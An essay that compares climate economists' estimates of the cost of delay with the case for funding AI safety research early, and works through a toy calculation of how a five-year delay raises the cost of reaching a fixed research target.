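In 2012 sixteen scientists cited work by the economist William Nordhaus to argue that the world could wait fifty years to act on climate change, because waiting had a very high ratio of benefits to costs. Nordhaus replied that the ratio was the wrong test and that his results put the cost of waiting at $2.3 trillion in 2005 prices. A policy that costs 1 and returns 5 has a better ratio than one that costs 10 and returns 25, but its net benefit is only 4 instead of 15. Critics of the AI safety movement risk the same mistake. They naturally judge it by the ratio of alignment progress to capabilities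 progress, because it set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities.

These estimates were possible because climate economists had several things that AI researchers lack. Instruments measure the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, and physicists can estimate, within a range, how much warming it causes. Economists could make both runs of a model reach the same target, whereas AI experts have not agreed on what level of preparedness would be enough. Economists also had decades of records of what it costs to build a wind farm or close a coal plant. Some climate policies are wasteful, but burning less coal does not bring a climate disaster closer, whereas some work meant to make AI safer may have made AI arrive sooner.

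Even with these advantages, economists still argue about how much damage warming will do and how to value harm to people not yet born. The studies behind the 40% average had quite different results.

AI researchers could still copy the narrower of the two calculations by fixing a modest target and working out what it costs to reach it late. Suppose a fixed amount of safety research has to be ready in ten years, and doubling a year's budget yields 23% more research, as in Cook and Corlouer's model. Leave aside interest and obsolescence. If a funder who starts now and spends evenly over the ten years needs $100 million, a funder who starts five years late needs about $500 million to fit the same research into half the time.

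But that result depends on how quickly returns diminish, which Cook and Corlouer guessed. If doubling the budget yielded 52% more research, the late funder would need only about $160 million. So a five-year delay raises the cost by anywhere from 60% to 400%, depending on a rate that nobody has measured. Funders could begin to measure it by recording what research groups produce before and after a large budget increase.
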